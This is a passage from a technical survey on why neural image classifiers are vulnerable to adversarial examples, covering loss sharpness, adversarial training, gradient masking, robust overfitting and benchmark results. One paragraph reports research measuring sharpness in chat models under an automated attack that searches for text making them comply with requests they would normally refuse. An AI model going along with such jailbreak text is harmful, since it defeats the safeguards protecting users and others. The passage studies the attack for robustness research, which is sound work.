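
$$\log(1+2^{-0.99})-\log(1+2^{-1})\approx0.00232 .$$

The published bound allows a rise of 0.000011, so the true increase is more than 210 times as large. Nearly all of the increase comes from the missing term, because the loss has a slope of about 0.231 in the input, and $0.231\times0.01=0.00231$.

The problem remains when predictions are confident. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the scores has size $1-p_y$, and the curvature is $p_y(1-p_y)$. Both shrink at the same rate as $p_y$ approaches 1, so the slope still dominates for small perturbations. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on a single example reaches zero only in the limit of infinite weights.

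#### The repaired bound

Opazo's corrected bound keeps the first-order term. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and $D$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes, then for every feature change $d$,

$$\text{rise in loss}\;\le\;\|g\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2 .$$

In the three-point example, this gives 0.002317 for the change from 1 to 0.99, almost exactly the true increase. The corrected bound guarantees that the loss rises by at most 0.0001 for changes up to about 0.0004. The published bound allowed changes up to 0.03, roughly 70 times as large.

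The correction also removes another weakness of relative sharpness. Adding the same vector to every class's weights adds the same amount to every score, so the probabilities do not change, but $\|W\|^2$ and therefore $\kappa$ do. In the example, adding 100 to both weights raises $\kappa$ from 0.21 to about 8,950. Subtracting the average weight vector from every row prevents this. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets the subtraction made little difference, because relative sharpness started only 10–12% above its centred value and approached that value during training.

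Opazo tested the missing term on all 10,240 combinations of five trained CIFAR-10 ResNets and 2,048 test images. For each, he moved the last-layer features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Changes of up to 0.3% of the features' length raised the loss by more than the curvature term in every case. At 0.1%, the first-order term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term. The corrected bound held in every test and was nearly exact for the smallest changes, but at 1% it was typically 38 times too high.

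These tests changed features rather than images, so a guarantee for images would also require a reliable limit on how fast the features from the earlier layers change as the image changes. Curvature alone cannot provide a guarantee, and the size of the gradient matters more when the perturbation is small. The scaling experiments and the measurements during attacks do not depend on the faulty bound.

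### Sharpness of the ordinary loss

Yao and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that sharp minima are associated with adversarial vulnerability. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes (the number of examples used for each gradient estimate) and stopped each run at a training loss of 0.001 or lower. All the networks classified every training image correctly. The table shows results for one architecture under an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.02 per coordinate.

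| Batch size | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Test accuracy, clean | Test accuracy, attacked | Length of input gradient, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 77.68% | 30.38% | 20.41 |
| 64 | 0.77 | 77.32% | 32.59% | 21.47 |
| 128 | 1.33 | 78.84% | 25.20% | 13.98 |
| 512 | 16.88 | 79.25% | 12.94% | 10.42 |
| 2,048 | 80.18 | 77.31% | 3.77% | 18.08 |

Between the smallest and largest batch sizes, the top eigenvalue grew 125-fold and accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 4%, while clean accuracy barely changed. Yao and colleagues found the same trend with another CIFAR-10 network and with a residual network on CIFAR-100. They repeated every experiment at least three times, and using a ten-step version of the attack did not change the results. The networks fit their training data equally well, so the choice of solution affects robustness.

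It is less clear that sharpness is what makes networks trained with large batches easier to attack. Batch size also changes the noise in the gradients and, for a fixed number of passes through the data, the number of updates. The eigenvalues used to measure sharpness are not adjusted for the size of the weights. Yao and colleagues also could not find the expected link between vulnerability and the gradient or curvature of the loss with respect to the input. The network trained with a batch size of 512 had a smaller input gradient and less input curvature than the one trained with 32, but it was much easier to attack. Even the flattest network in the table lost more than half its accuracy under attack, so avoiding sharp minima would leave most of the problem unsolved.

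Robustness can also affect sharpness. When Yao and colleagues adversarially trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for ten more epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy under FGSM rose from 15% to 63% and its Hessian eigenvalues became smaller. Robustness and flatness could therefore be correlated because methods that improve robustness also flatten the loss. This effect is not universal, however. Walter and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kanai and colleagues in which making the loss smoother in the input often made it less flat in the weights.

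### Sharpness of the robust loss

Stutz and colleagues measured flatness in the robust loss $R(\theta)$, the loss on attacked images. Their average-case measure is

$$\mathbb E_\nu\big[R(\theta+\nu)\big]-R(\theta),$$

where $\nu$ is a random weight change whose size in each layer is at most half that layer's weights. They compute a new attack after every weight change, because an attack on the original network might no longer be the strongest. Their worst-case measure searches for the most harmful weight change and the most harmful image changes together, within a much smaller radius.

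They applied these measures to many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, mostly with a ResNet-18 and a max-norm budget of 8/255. The average-case sharpness of the robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with the robust loss on test images, compared with 0.27 for the average-case sharpness of the ordinary loss. The worst-case sharpness of the robust loss had a correlation of 0.54. The largest Hessian eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness across networks, though it followed changes in robustness during a single training run.

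The correlation of 0.85 partly reflects the networks' confidence. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of $\log10\approx2.3$. Many of the networks had a robust loss above that because they were confident in wrong answers. Stutz and colleagues found that in this range, a lower robust loss mostly meant that networks were less confident in their errors, rather than that they made fewer of them.

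All the networks had undergone adversarial training, so the correlation concerns why some robust networks are better than others, not why ordinary networks are fragile. Flatness of the robust loss means that a network's performance under attack is stable when the weights change, but that performance could still be poor.

### Experiments that flatten the loss on purpose

Correlations cannot separate the effect of flatness from the effects of other differences between networks. A better test is to change the training method so that it favours flat minima and then measure robustness.

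Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this within adversarial training. It perturbs the images to raise the loss, then also perturbs the weights, and minimises the loss that results:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\nu}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_{\|r_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta+\nu,\,x_i+r_i,\,y_i),$$

where $\nu$ is small relative to the weights of each layer. Wu and colleagues judged flatness only from plots of the loss. Stutz and colleagues measured it and compared the method with others. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to favour wide valleys, and weight averaging takes an average of the weights along the training run. The table gives the share of attacked test images that each network misclassified under AutoAttack, both at the end of training and when Stutz and colleagues kept the best earlier version of the network. The sharpness figures are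 for the end of training.

| Method | Error under attack, end of training | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Error under attack, best earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6% |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9% |
| Weight averaging | 60.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 | 53.0% |
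| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |

Adversarial weight perturbation made the robust loss much flatter and reduced the error at the end of training by 8.5 percentage points. The reduction was only 1 point when training could stop early both with and without the perturbation. Most of the benefit therefore came from limiting robust overfitting, the loss of robustness on new images late in adversarial training.

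The other methods show that a flatter loss does not always come with greater robustness. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest robust loss by the average-case measure, but with early stopping its error was 2.3 points higher than with standard adversarial training. At the end of training, weight averaging had about as sharp a robust loss as standard adversarial training, but its error with early stopping was lower. Stutz and colleagues tested 1,000 images, which gives each error rate a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the small differences are uncertain. The large advantage of extra unlabelled images is clearer, but adding data changes much more than flatness. Stutz and colleagues also report that stopping early consistently makes networks flatter and more robust.

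#### Sharpness-aware minimisation without attacks

A more direct test of the sharpness reading is to flatten the ordinary loss and never show the network an adversarial example. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains on the objective

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}L(\theta+\Delta).$$

In practice, each SAM step first moves the weights a distance $\gamma$ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Walter and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues reporting that SAM alone can improve adversarial robustness, but add that methods that favour flatness have not been enough to achieve strong robustness.

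The linear model suggests why the effect might be limited. If we apply SAM to one example at a time with the logistic loss, it minimises

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\gamma\|x\|-y\,w\cdot x}\big),$$

while adversarial training with a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$ minimises

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\epsilon\|w\|-y\,w\cdot x}\big).$$

SAM subtracts a fixed amount from the score, which the model can offset by scaling up $w$. This raises confidence but leaves the margin unchanged. Under adversarial training, the penalty grows with $w$, so scaling helps only if the margin already exceeds $\epsilon$. If SAM's radius were proportional to the size of the weights, the two objectives would be the same for a suitable $\gamma$. This calculation covers only a linear classifier, and SAM changes all the layers of a deep network, so it could have other effects there.

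#### Augmentation and distributed training

Yoo and Yoon study data augmentation, a less direct way to flatten the loss by training on altered copies of each image. They prove that if the copies cover a small ball around every original, the sharpest perfect fit to the augmented data is at least as flat as the sharpest perfect fit to the original data. In experiments with five augmentation methods, those that produced many images close to the originals tended to improve robustness more consistently across common corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of domain. This fits the flatness explanation, but training on such images also directly teaches the network to give the same answer for nearby inputs.

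*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) compares adversarial training of one shared model with decentralised training, in which several computers each train a copy and exchange weights only with their neighbours. Flatness and robustness moved in opposite directions in this study. The paper proves that with large batches and small perturbation budgets, the decentralised methods escape local minima faster and so favour flatter ones. Experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet agreed with this for weak attacks.

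With stronger attacks, the decentralised networks were sometimes sharper than the shared one but still more accurate on both clean and attacked images. Cao and colleagues conclude that flatness matters but is not the only factor, and they attribute part of the difference to the shared model's poorer progress on the training objective.

### Language models

Walter and colleagues applied their measure to three open chat models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. They used an attack from Zou and colleagues (2023), which searches for text that makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. In individual attacks, relative sharpness first rose and then fell, much as it did for images.

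This result describes what happens during an attack and does not test whether flatter language models are harder to attack. The theory also fits these models less well. Walter and colleagues note that their argument about earlier layers fails for transformers, because attention, the operation that combines information from different words, can add curvature. An attacker also replaces whole pieces of text instead of making a small continuous change. Finally, pretraining seems to end while the loss can still fall, so a language model may not be at a minimum. The gradient is then not zero even on average, and curvature alone is even less useful for predicting how the loss will change.

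## Training directly for robustness, and how non-convexity hinders it

Adversarial training makes networks far more robust than ordinary training does, although both minimise a non-convex loss. On CIFAR-10, the best published networks classify about three quarters of test images correctly under strong attacks with a max-norm budget of 8/255, while an ordinary network classifies none correctly. Non-convexity can stop small networks from learning anything during adversarial training, and it can make a fragile network look robust. But most of the recent gains came from more data and larger models, and the main remaining problem for large networks is poor robustness on images outside the training set.

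### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated adversarial training as a min-max problem, $\min_\theta\mathbb E\big[\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta,x+r,y)\big]$. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the search for weights. They applied this method to CIFAR-10.

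1. Take a batch of images and give each a random perturbation $r$ within the budget, which was 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel.
2. Climb the input-space loss by projected gradient ascent, $r\leftarrow\Pi\big(r+a\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(\theta,x+r,y))\big)$, where $\Pi$ cuts every coordinate back to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size $a=2$.
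3. Hold the perturbations fixed and make an ordinary gradient descent update of the weights on the perturbed batch.

Each attack step needs a gradient of its own, so one weight update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

The outer problem is non-convex for the same reasons as ordinary training. The inner problem, the attacker's, is a maximisation, which is easy when the loss is concave in the input because every local maximum is then global. A network's loss is not concave in the input, but this alone does not make the attacker's problem hard. The loss of logistic regression is not concave in the input either, yet an exact formula gives the worst perturbation.

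General theory offers few guarantees when both halves are difficult. Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, note that finding even a local Nash equilibrium is then NP-hard, and that one may not exist. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its choice alone. They give the example

$$\min_{-1\le\theta\le1}\;\max_{-2\le\alpha\le2}\;\big(-\theta^2+\alpha^2+4\theta\alpha\big).$$

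The only candidate is $\theta=\alpha=0$, where both slopes are zero, but there either side gains by moving slightly in any direction.

Adversarial training does not need an equilibrium, because the attacker responds to weights that are already fixed. In the example, the best response is $\alpha=2$ for positive $\theta$ and $\alpha=-2$ for negative $\theta$, which gives a value of $4+8|\theta|-\theta^2$ with a minimum at $\theta=0$. Nouiehed and colleagues prove that taking several ascent steps before each descent step leads to an approximate stationary point if the inner problem is concave, or if it is unconstrained and all its stationary points are global maxima. An attack on a deep network generally meets neither condition, so only experiments can show whether the method works there.

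### How well gradient ascent solves the attacker's problem

To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient ascent on several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, starting from 100,000 random points within the budget for each image and continuing until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. The input-space loss therefore has many separate peaks of nearly equal height, so an attacker does about as well at any of them.

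Higher peaks could still exist, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. If none of 100,000 starts reached one, then at 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to one for that image. AutoAttack, a later and stronger combination of attacks, lowered the measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two percentage points. Their network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard that retests published defences with AutoAttack, lists a network from the same paper at 44.04%.

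*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that the attack's gradient ascent converges in a simple case: a two-layer network with random weights, a smooth version of ReLU, squared error and a small Euclidean limit on the perturbation. With high probability, the loss has a clear slope everywhere inside the allowed ball, so the ascent reaches the ball's surface. The surface has no saddle points where the ascent could stall. With step size $\eta$, the attack gets within a distance of order $\sqrt\eta$ of a local maximum in order $1/\eta^2$ steps.

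The theorem requires a width of order $d^{5/2}$, which for MNIST images means about 17 million hidden units, ignoring constant factors. It also covers only the start of training, when the weights are still random, and it guarantees a local maximum rather than a global one. A local maximum is good enough because the local maxima have similar heights, as Mądry and colleagues observed.

Adversarial training does not seem to need a precise solution. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, point out that faster methods with weaker attacks can also produce robust networks, and that nobody fully understands why. RobustBench lists one such network at 43.21% robust accuracy, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' much larger network.

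An attack can be too weak to train with, however. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step FGSM attack at a large perturbation budget, the networks resisted FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear around each image that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, so training with FGSM is reasonable.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients do not lead an attacker to adversarial examples that exist within the budget. For example, the loss of the fragile one-unit network with output $100\max(0,x-1)$ is flat below $x=1$, so an attack that starts from the training example at 0.9 has no gradient to follow, although the output is wrong at 1.1. With a budget of 0.2, a random start lands on the slope a quarter of the time, so ten restarts find the adversarial example about 94% of the time. In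 an image with thousands of pixels, the sloping region could be far too small for random starts to find.

Training against the failed attack would not repair this network. The unit is off at the point where the attack stops, so every weight gradient is zero there too. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes more generally that a poor solution to the inner problem can give a zero direction for the weights, which stops descent.

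Several published defences lost much of their apparent robustness when researchers designed attacks specifically for them. Two examples are MeanSparse, which removes small variations in a network's features, and a stable neural ODE, which passes the features through a differential equation. Both start from an adversarially trained network. The table compares RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

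| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the best known attack | Original network, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Stable neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

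Each defence seemed to improve on the original network under AutoAttack, but that gain disappeared under the best known attack, where the defended network did slightly worse than the original. All these accuracies are upper bounds, and the original networks may not have been tested with attacks designed for them. Accuracy fell more drastically for k-Winners-Take-All, an activation function that keeps only the largest responses in a layer. It dropped from 18.50% to 7.40% when the attacker used more restarts and an attack that needs no gradients.

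In these cases, a loss that is rugged or flat in input space hides the network's fragility by making adversarial examples harder to find. It doesn't change the robustness margin, which depends only on where the decision boundary lies.

One way to detect masking is to compare direct attacks with attacks that don't use the network's own gradients. Direct attacks should be stronger because they use more information. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues passes this test. Its accuracy was 50.0% under a direct seven-step attack, 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from an ordinary network.

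The MNIST networks that Liu and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.4 fail this test. They classified 91.4% of images correctly under PGD but only 80.4% under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. PGD had therefore missed many adversarial examples, even for networks trained against it. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed the expected order, with 45.0% accuracy under PGD and 49.4% under Square Attack. The reassuring results of the restart experiment therefore do not hold for every dataset and budget.

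### The gradient of the robust loss

The weight update treats each perturbed image as an ordinary training example, although the worst perturbation changes when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, justifies this for a smooth loss with a unique worst perturbation $r^*$:

$$\nabla_\theta\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta,x+r,y)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,x+r^*,y).$$

The theorem does not strictly apply, because ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds $r^*$ only approximately. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this, but they report that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes the same limitation and also finds that the method works in practice.

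Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) found in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that even a gradient step computed at an exactly optimal perturbation can raise the robust loss, whatever the step size. This can happen when several perturbations are equally harmful. Suppose two perturbations A and B of an image give the same loss, with weight gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. Moving the weights by $-0.1\times(1,2)$ lowers the loss under A by 0.5 but raises the loss under B by 0.3. The robust loss is the larger of the two, so it rises. Moving by $-0.1\times(1,0)$, along the average of the two gradients, lowers both by 0.1.

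Latorre and colleagues' method looks for such a direction by combining the gradients from several perturbations, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. Yet ordinary PGD training works better on ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The flaw does not come from non-convexity, because the robust loss in the example is the larger of two linear functions, which is convex.

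### What large budgets do to training

Liu and colleagues examined how the robust loss changes as the budget grows. Their simplest example has one weight $\theta$, the input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$, which falls as $\theta$ becomes more negative. With a budget of $\epsilon$, the robust loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{\theta+\epsilon|\theta|}\big).$$

The slope of the loss jumps at $\theta=0$ from $(1-\epsilon)/2$ on the left to $(1+\epsilon)/2$ on the right. For $\epsilon=0.6$ these slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so training can lower the loss by making $\theta$ negative. For $\epsilon=1.2$ they are $-0.1$ and $1.1$, so the minimum is at $\theta=0$, where the model gives every input the same score.

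Liu and colleagues prove that the same happens to linear classifiers with three or more classes. Above some budget, the optimal weights are all zero, which gives a constant classifier. In the earlier one-weight example, no robust classifier exists because the attacker can reverse the sign of the input, but training can also collapse when a useful robust classifier does exist. One example is logistic regression with a single weight and no bias, trained on nine positive examples at $x=0.5$ and one example mislabelled as positive at $x=-3.5$. With a budget of 0.2, any positive weight classifies nine of the ten examples robustly, yet the robust loss is lowest at zero weight. The robust loss is convex here, so a better optimiser would also reach zero weight.

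The jump in slope also makes optimisation harder. Under smoothness assumptions, Liu and colleagues show that the gradients at two weight settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ can differ by as much as

$$L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\epsilon L_{\theta x},$$

where $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ limit how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights and with the input. In ordinary training $\epsilon$ is zero, so nearby weights have nearly the same gradient. In adversarial training the second term remains however close the weights are, because the worst perturbation can change abruptly. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering. Near such a kink the gradient need not shrink, so steps of fixed size keep jumping from one side to the other. Kinks also occur in convex problems, as the one-weight example shows, so scattering is not evidence of non-convexity.

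Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with adversarial budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. During the first 2,000 updates, networks with larger budgets had smaller gradients, moved less far from their starting weights and reduced their training error more slowly. During the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training but larger for larger budgets, as if the weights were still bouncing around. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian also grew with the budget, so training with larger budgets ended in sharper minima of the robust loss. Moving the weights along the sharpest direction changed the adversarial perturbations a great deal, while moving them along a random direction had little effect.

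When Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, it predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training gave an accurate classifier. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity, since a decision boundary that correctly separates all the perturbed images is more complicated than one that separates only the original images.

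Liu and colleagues offer an explanation that better fits the robust-training reading. If every unit in a layer is inactive for all examples, the output is constant and no gradient reaches the earlier layers. Adversarial training encourages inactive units because they do not respond to perturbations, and a narrow layer can lose all of its units this way. They argue that in many cases a small network has robust solutions that adversarial training with a constant perturbation budget fails to find. Their evidence is that researchers have obtained small robust networks by removing weights from large ones.

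#### Starting with a small budget

If training gets stuck early because the budget is too large, increasing it gradually should help. Liu and colleagues' linear schedule starts with a budget near zero and raises it by the same amount every epoch until it reaches the target, while a second schedule follows a cosine curve. On MNIST, both schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget did.

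Liu and colleagues then tested each network with five attacks, including Square Attack. The table compares a constant budget with the linear schedule and gives the average accuracy under whichever attack was most successful. For the last two rows, they restarted the learning rate twice during training and combined the predictions of three saved networks.

| Network, dataset and budget | Schedule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
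|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, 0.4 | Constant | 98.44% | 80.42% |
| LeNet, MNIST, 0.4 | Linear | 98.94% | 82.95% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constant | 71.75% | 41.35% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Linear | 76.44% | 41.61% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constant | 81.38% | 42.74% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Linear | 81.45% | 44.31% |
| Three ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Constant | 79.00% | 49.02% |
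| Three ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Linear | 79.74% | 49.32% |

The schedule improved every result, but accuracy under attack rose by only 0.3 to 2.5 points. Combining three networks added about 6 points even with a constant budget. A poor start therefore reduces robustness somewhat at these budgets, but it explains little of the gap between 44% and 100%. The schedule does not remove the kinks at the final budget, so this comparison does not measure their full effect.

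### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, a network becomes less robust on new images while the optimiser keeps reducing its loss on attacked training images. This is why early stopping made Stutz and colleagues' standard adversarially trained network more robust.

The error on attacked test images is the error on attacked training images plus the difference between the two, called the generalisation gap. A better optimiser can directly reduce only the training error. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a large enough network brings this error to almost zero, while the gap stays much larger than in ordinary training. Such networks fall short because they generalise poorly. Smaller networks may also have substantial error on attacked training images, and it is then hard to tell whether the optimiser is poor or the network has too little capacity.

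If generalisation is the obstacle, more training images should help. Wu, Song and colleagues tested this in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information from them by attention. They added up to 50 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images generated by a diffusion model and kept the architecture, objective, optimiser and number of epochs the same. When they switched from real images only to a mix with 90% synthetic images, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.85% to 73.77%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%.

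More varied images give the network more examples to fit and do not make the non-convex problem easier to optimise. A gain of 17 points from using them is therefore hard to explain if the main obstacle was getting stuck in poor local minima. The amount of data needed for robustness does not depend on the training landscape.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the leading RobustBench results as of April 2026 and those of Wu and colleagues, who evaluated their own networks. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the depth and the second is the width. All robust accuracies were measured under AutoAttack or a stronger attack.

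| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, first on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | 97.00% | 86.06% |
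| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, first on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |

The best CIFAR-10 network is about 21 percentage points less accurate under max-norm attacks than on clean images, and on CIFAR-100 the difference is 38 points. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still describe adversarial training as one of the most effective methods, but they consider the trade-off with clean accuracy unsolved.

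RobustBench's older entries help separate the effects of extra data and network size on CIFAR-10 progress. In one group's work, extra real images raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 65.87%. Larger networks also did better in another set of experiments with 100 million synthetic images, where robust accuracy was 58.50% for a small residual network, 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16.

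Better objectives and training recipes also contributed. Without extra data, the WideResNet-34-10 from Mądry and colleagues reached 44.04%, and the best later entry with that architecture reached 58.04%. Between them, TRADES reached 53.08% with an objective that combines the loss on clean images with a penalty on differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. These entries differ in other training settings, so the objective may not account for the whole improvement. With 20 million synthetic images, a newer loss function raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by only 0.4 points, from 67.31% to 67.73%.

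The effect of the optimiser depends on the architecture. Wu and colleagues replaced SGD with Lion, which uses only the sign of each weight's update. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with Lion reached a robust accuracy of 67.42%, compared with 67.31% in earlier work that used SGD. The optimiser mattered much more for their smaller vision transformer, which reached a clean accuracy of only 75.06% with SGD but 94.35% with Lion. Its robust accuracy with Lion was 71.31%. SGD therefore failed to find a much better solution that the same network could represent. However, vision transformers often train poorly with SGD even without attacks, so this difficulty is not specific to robustness.

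Longer training also helped when synthetic data were plentiful. Without early stopping, the larger transformer improved from 72.17% after 2,000 epochs to 74.97% after 10,000. So with enough data, further optimisation can improve robustness instead of damaging it.

### Two non-convex objectives compared

Mądry and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on MNIST using the same network. With ordinary training, the network classified 99.2% of clean images correctly but only 6.4% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. With adversarial training, it classified 98.8% of clean images correctly, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under their strongest attack.

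Both runs minimised a non-convex loss over the same set of possible weights. Liu and colleagues measured the robust loss as harder to optimise, with gradients that change more abruptly and sharper minima. If difficult optimisation were the main cause of fragility, adversarial training should have produced the more fragile network, but it produced the more robust one. The ordinary network is fragile because its objective does not reward robustness, and gradient descent found robust weights once the objective did.

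The narrower claim, that non-convexity hinders robust training, is partly right. The FGSM experiments show that training against a weak attack can fail because the attacker's problem is not concave. Narrow networks can collapse even though robust weights probably exist, and the wrong optimiser can leave a transformer far from its best solution. Using larger networks, increasing the attack budget gradually and choosing a suitable optimiser avoid much of this. For small two-layer networks, Bai and colleagues' convex program gave only slightly better robustness than gradient descent. No comparable solver exists for deep networks, so the total loss of robustness from non-convexity there is unknown.

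Implicit bias also matters in adversarial training. A large network can reach almost zero error on attacked training images, probably with many different weight settings, and these can differ in how robust they are on new images. Robust overfitting shows that training does not reliably end at the most robust weights it passes through, and a lower robust training loss would not be enough to correct this.

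## Causes proposed outside the training landscape

Several explanations attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the size of the network, limits on computation, or the way networks represent what they learn, rather than to the shape of the training loss. Each has support from a theorem or an experiment, but nobody has shown that any of them fully explains why image classifiers are fragile. Most imply that a network could be fragile even at a global minimum of the ordinary training loss.

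### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that predict the label well but that tiny changes can reverse. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an input into a number with mean zero and variance one. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb E[y f(x)]>0$. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

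$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}y\,f(x+r)\Big]>0 .$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, because both reduce the loss.

Suppose an input consists of two independent, normally distributed measurements. The first averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages $\pm0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first alone gives the correct label 84% of the time, and the second 98%. The most accurate classifier has weights $(1, 40)$ and is right 98.7% of the time, but changing the second measurement by 0.125 moves an average input to the decision boundary. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, would learn this classifier from enough data.

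To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues made small adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 training images so that an ordinary network assigned each one a chosen wrong class, then relabelled each image with that class. Nearly every image in the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

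| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary images. When the new class was random, some robust features could have leaked into the perturbations, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh that attributes a small part of the accuracy to this. Leakage is less likely to explain the last row, because the robust features there consistently point to the wrong class.

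In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features. They built new images that produced the same activity in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as the originals did. Ordinary training on these images gave a network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. Gradient descent on a non-convex loss can thus reach a fairly robust network without adversarial examples if the data are suitable.

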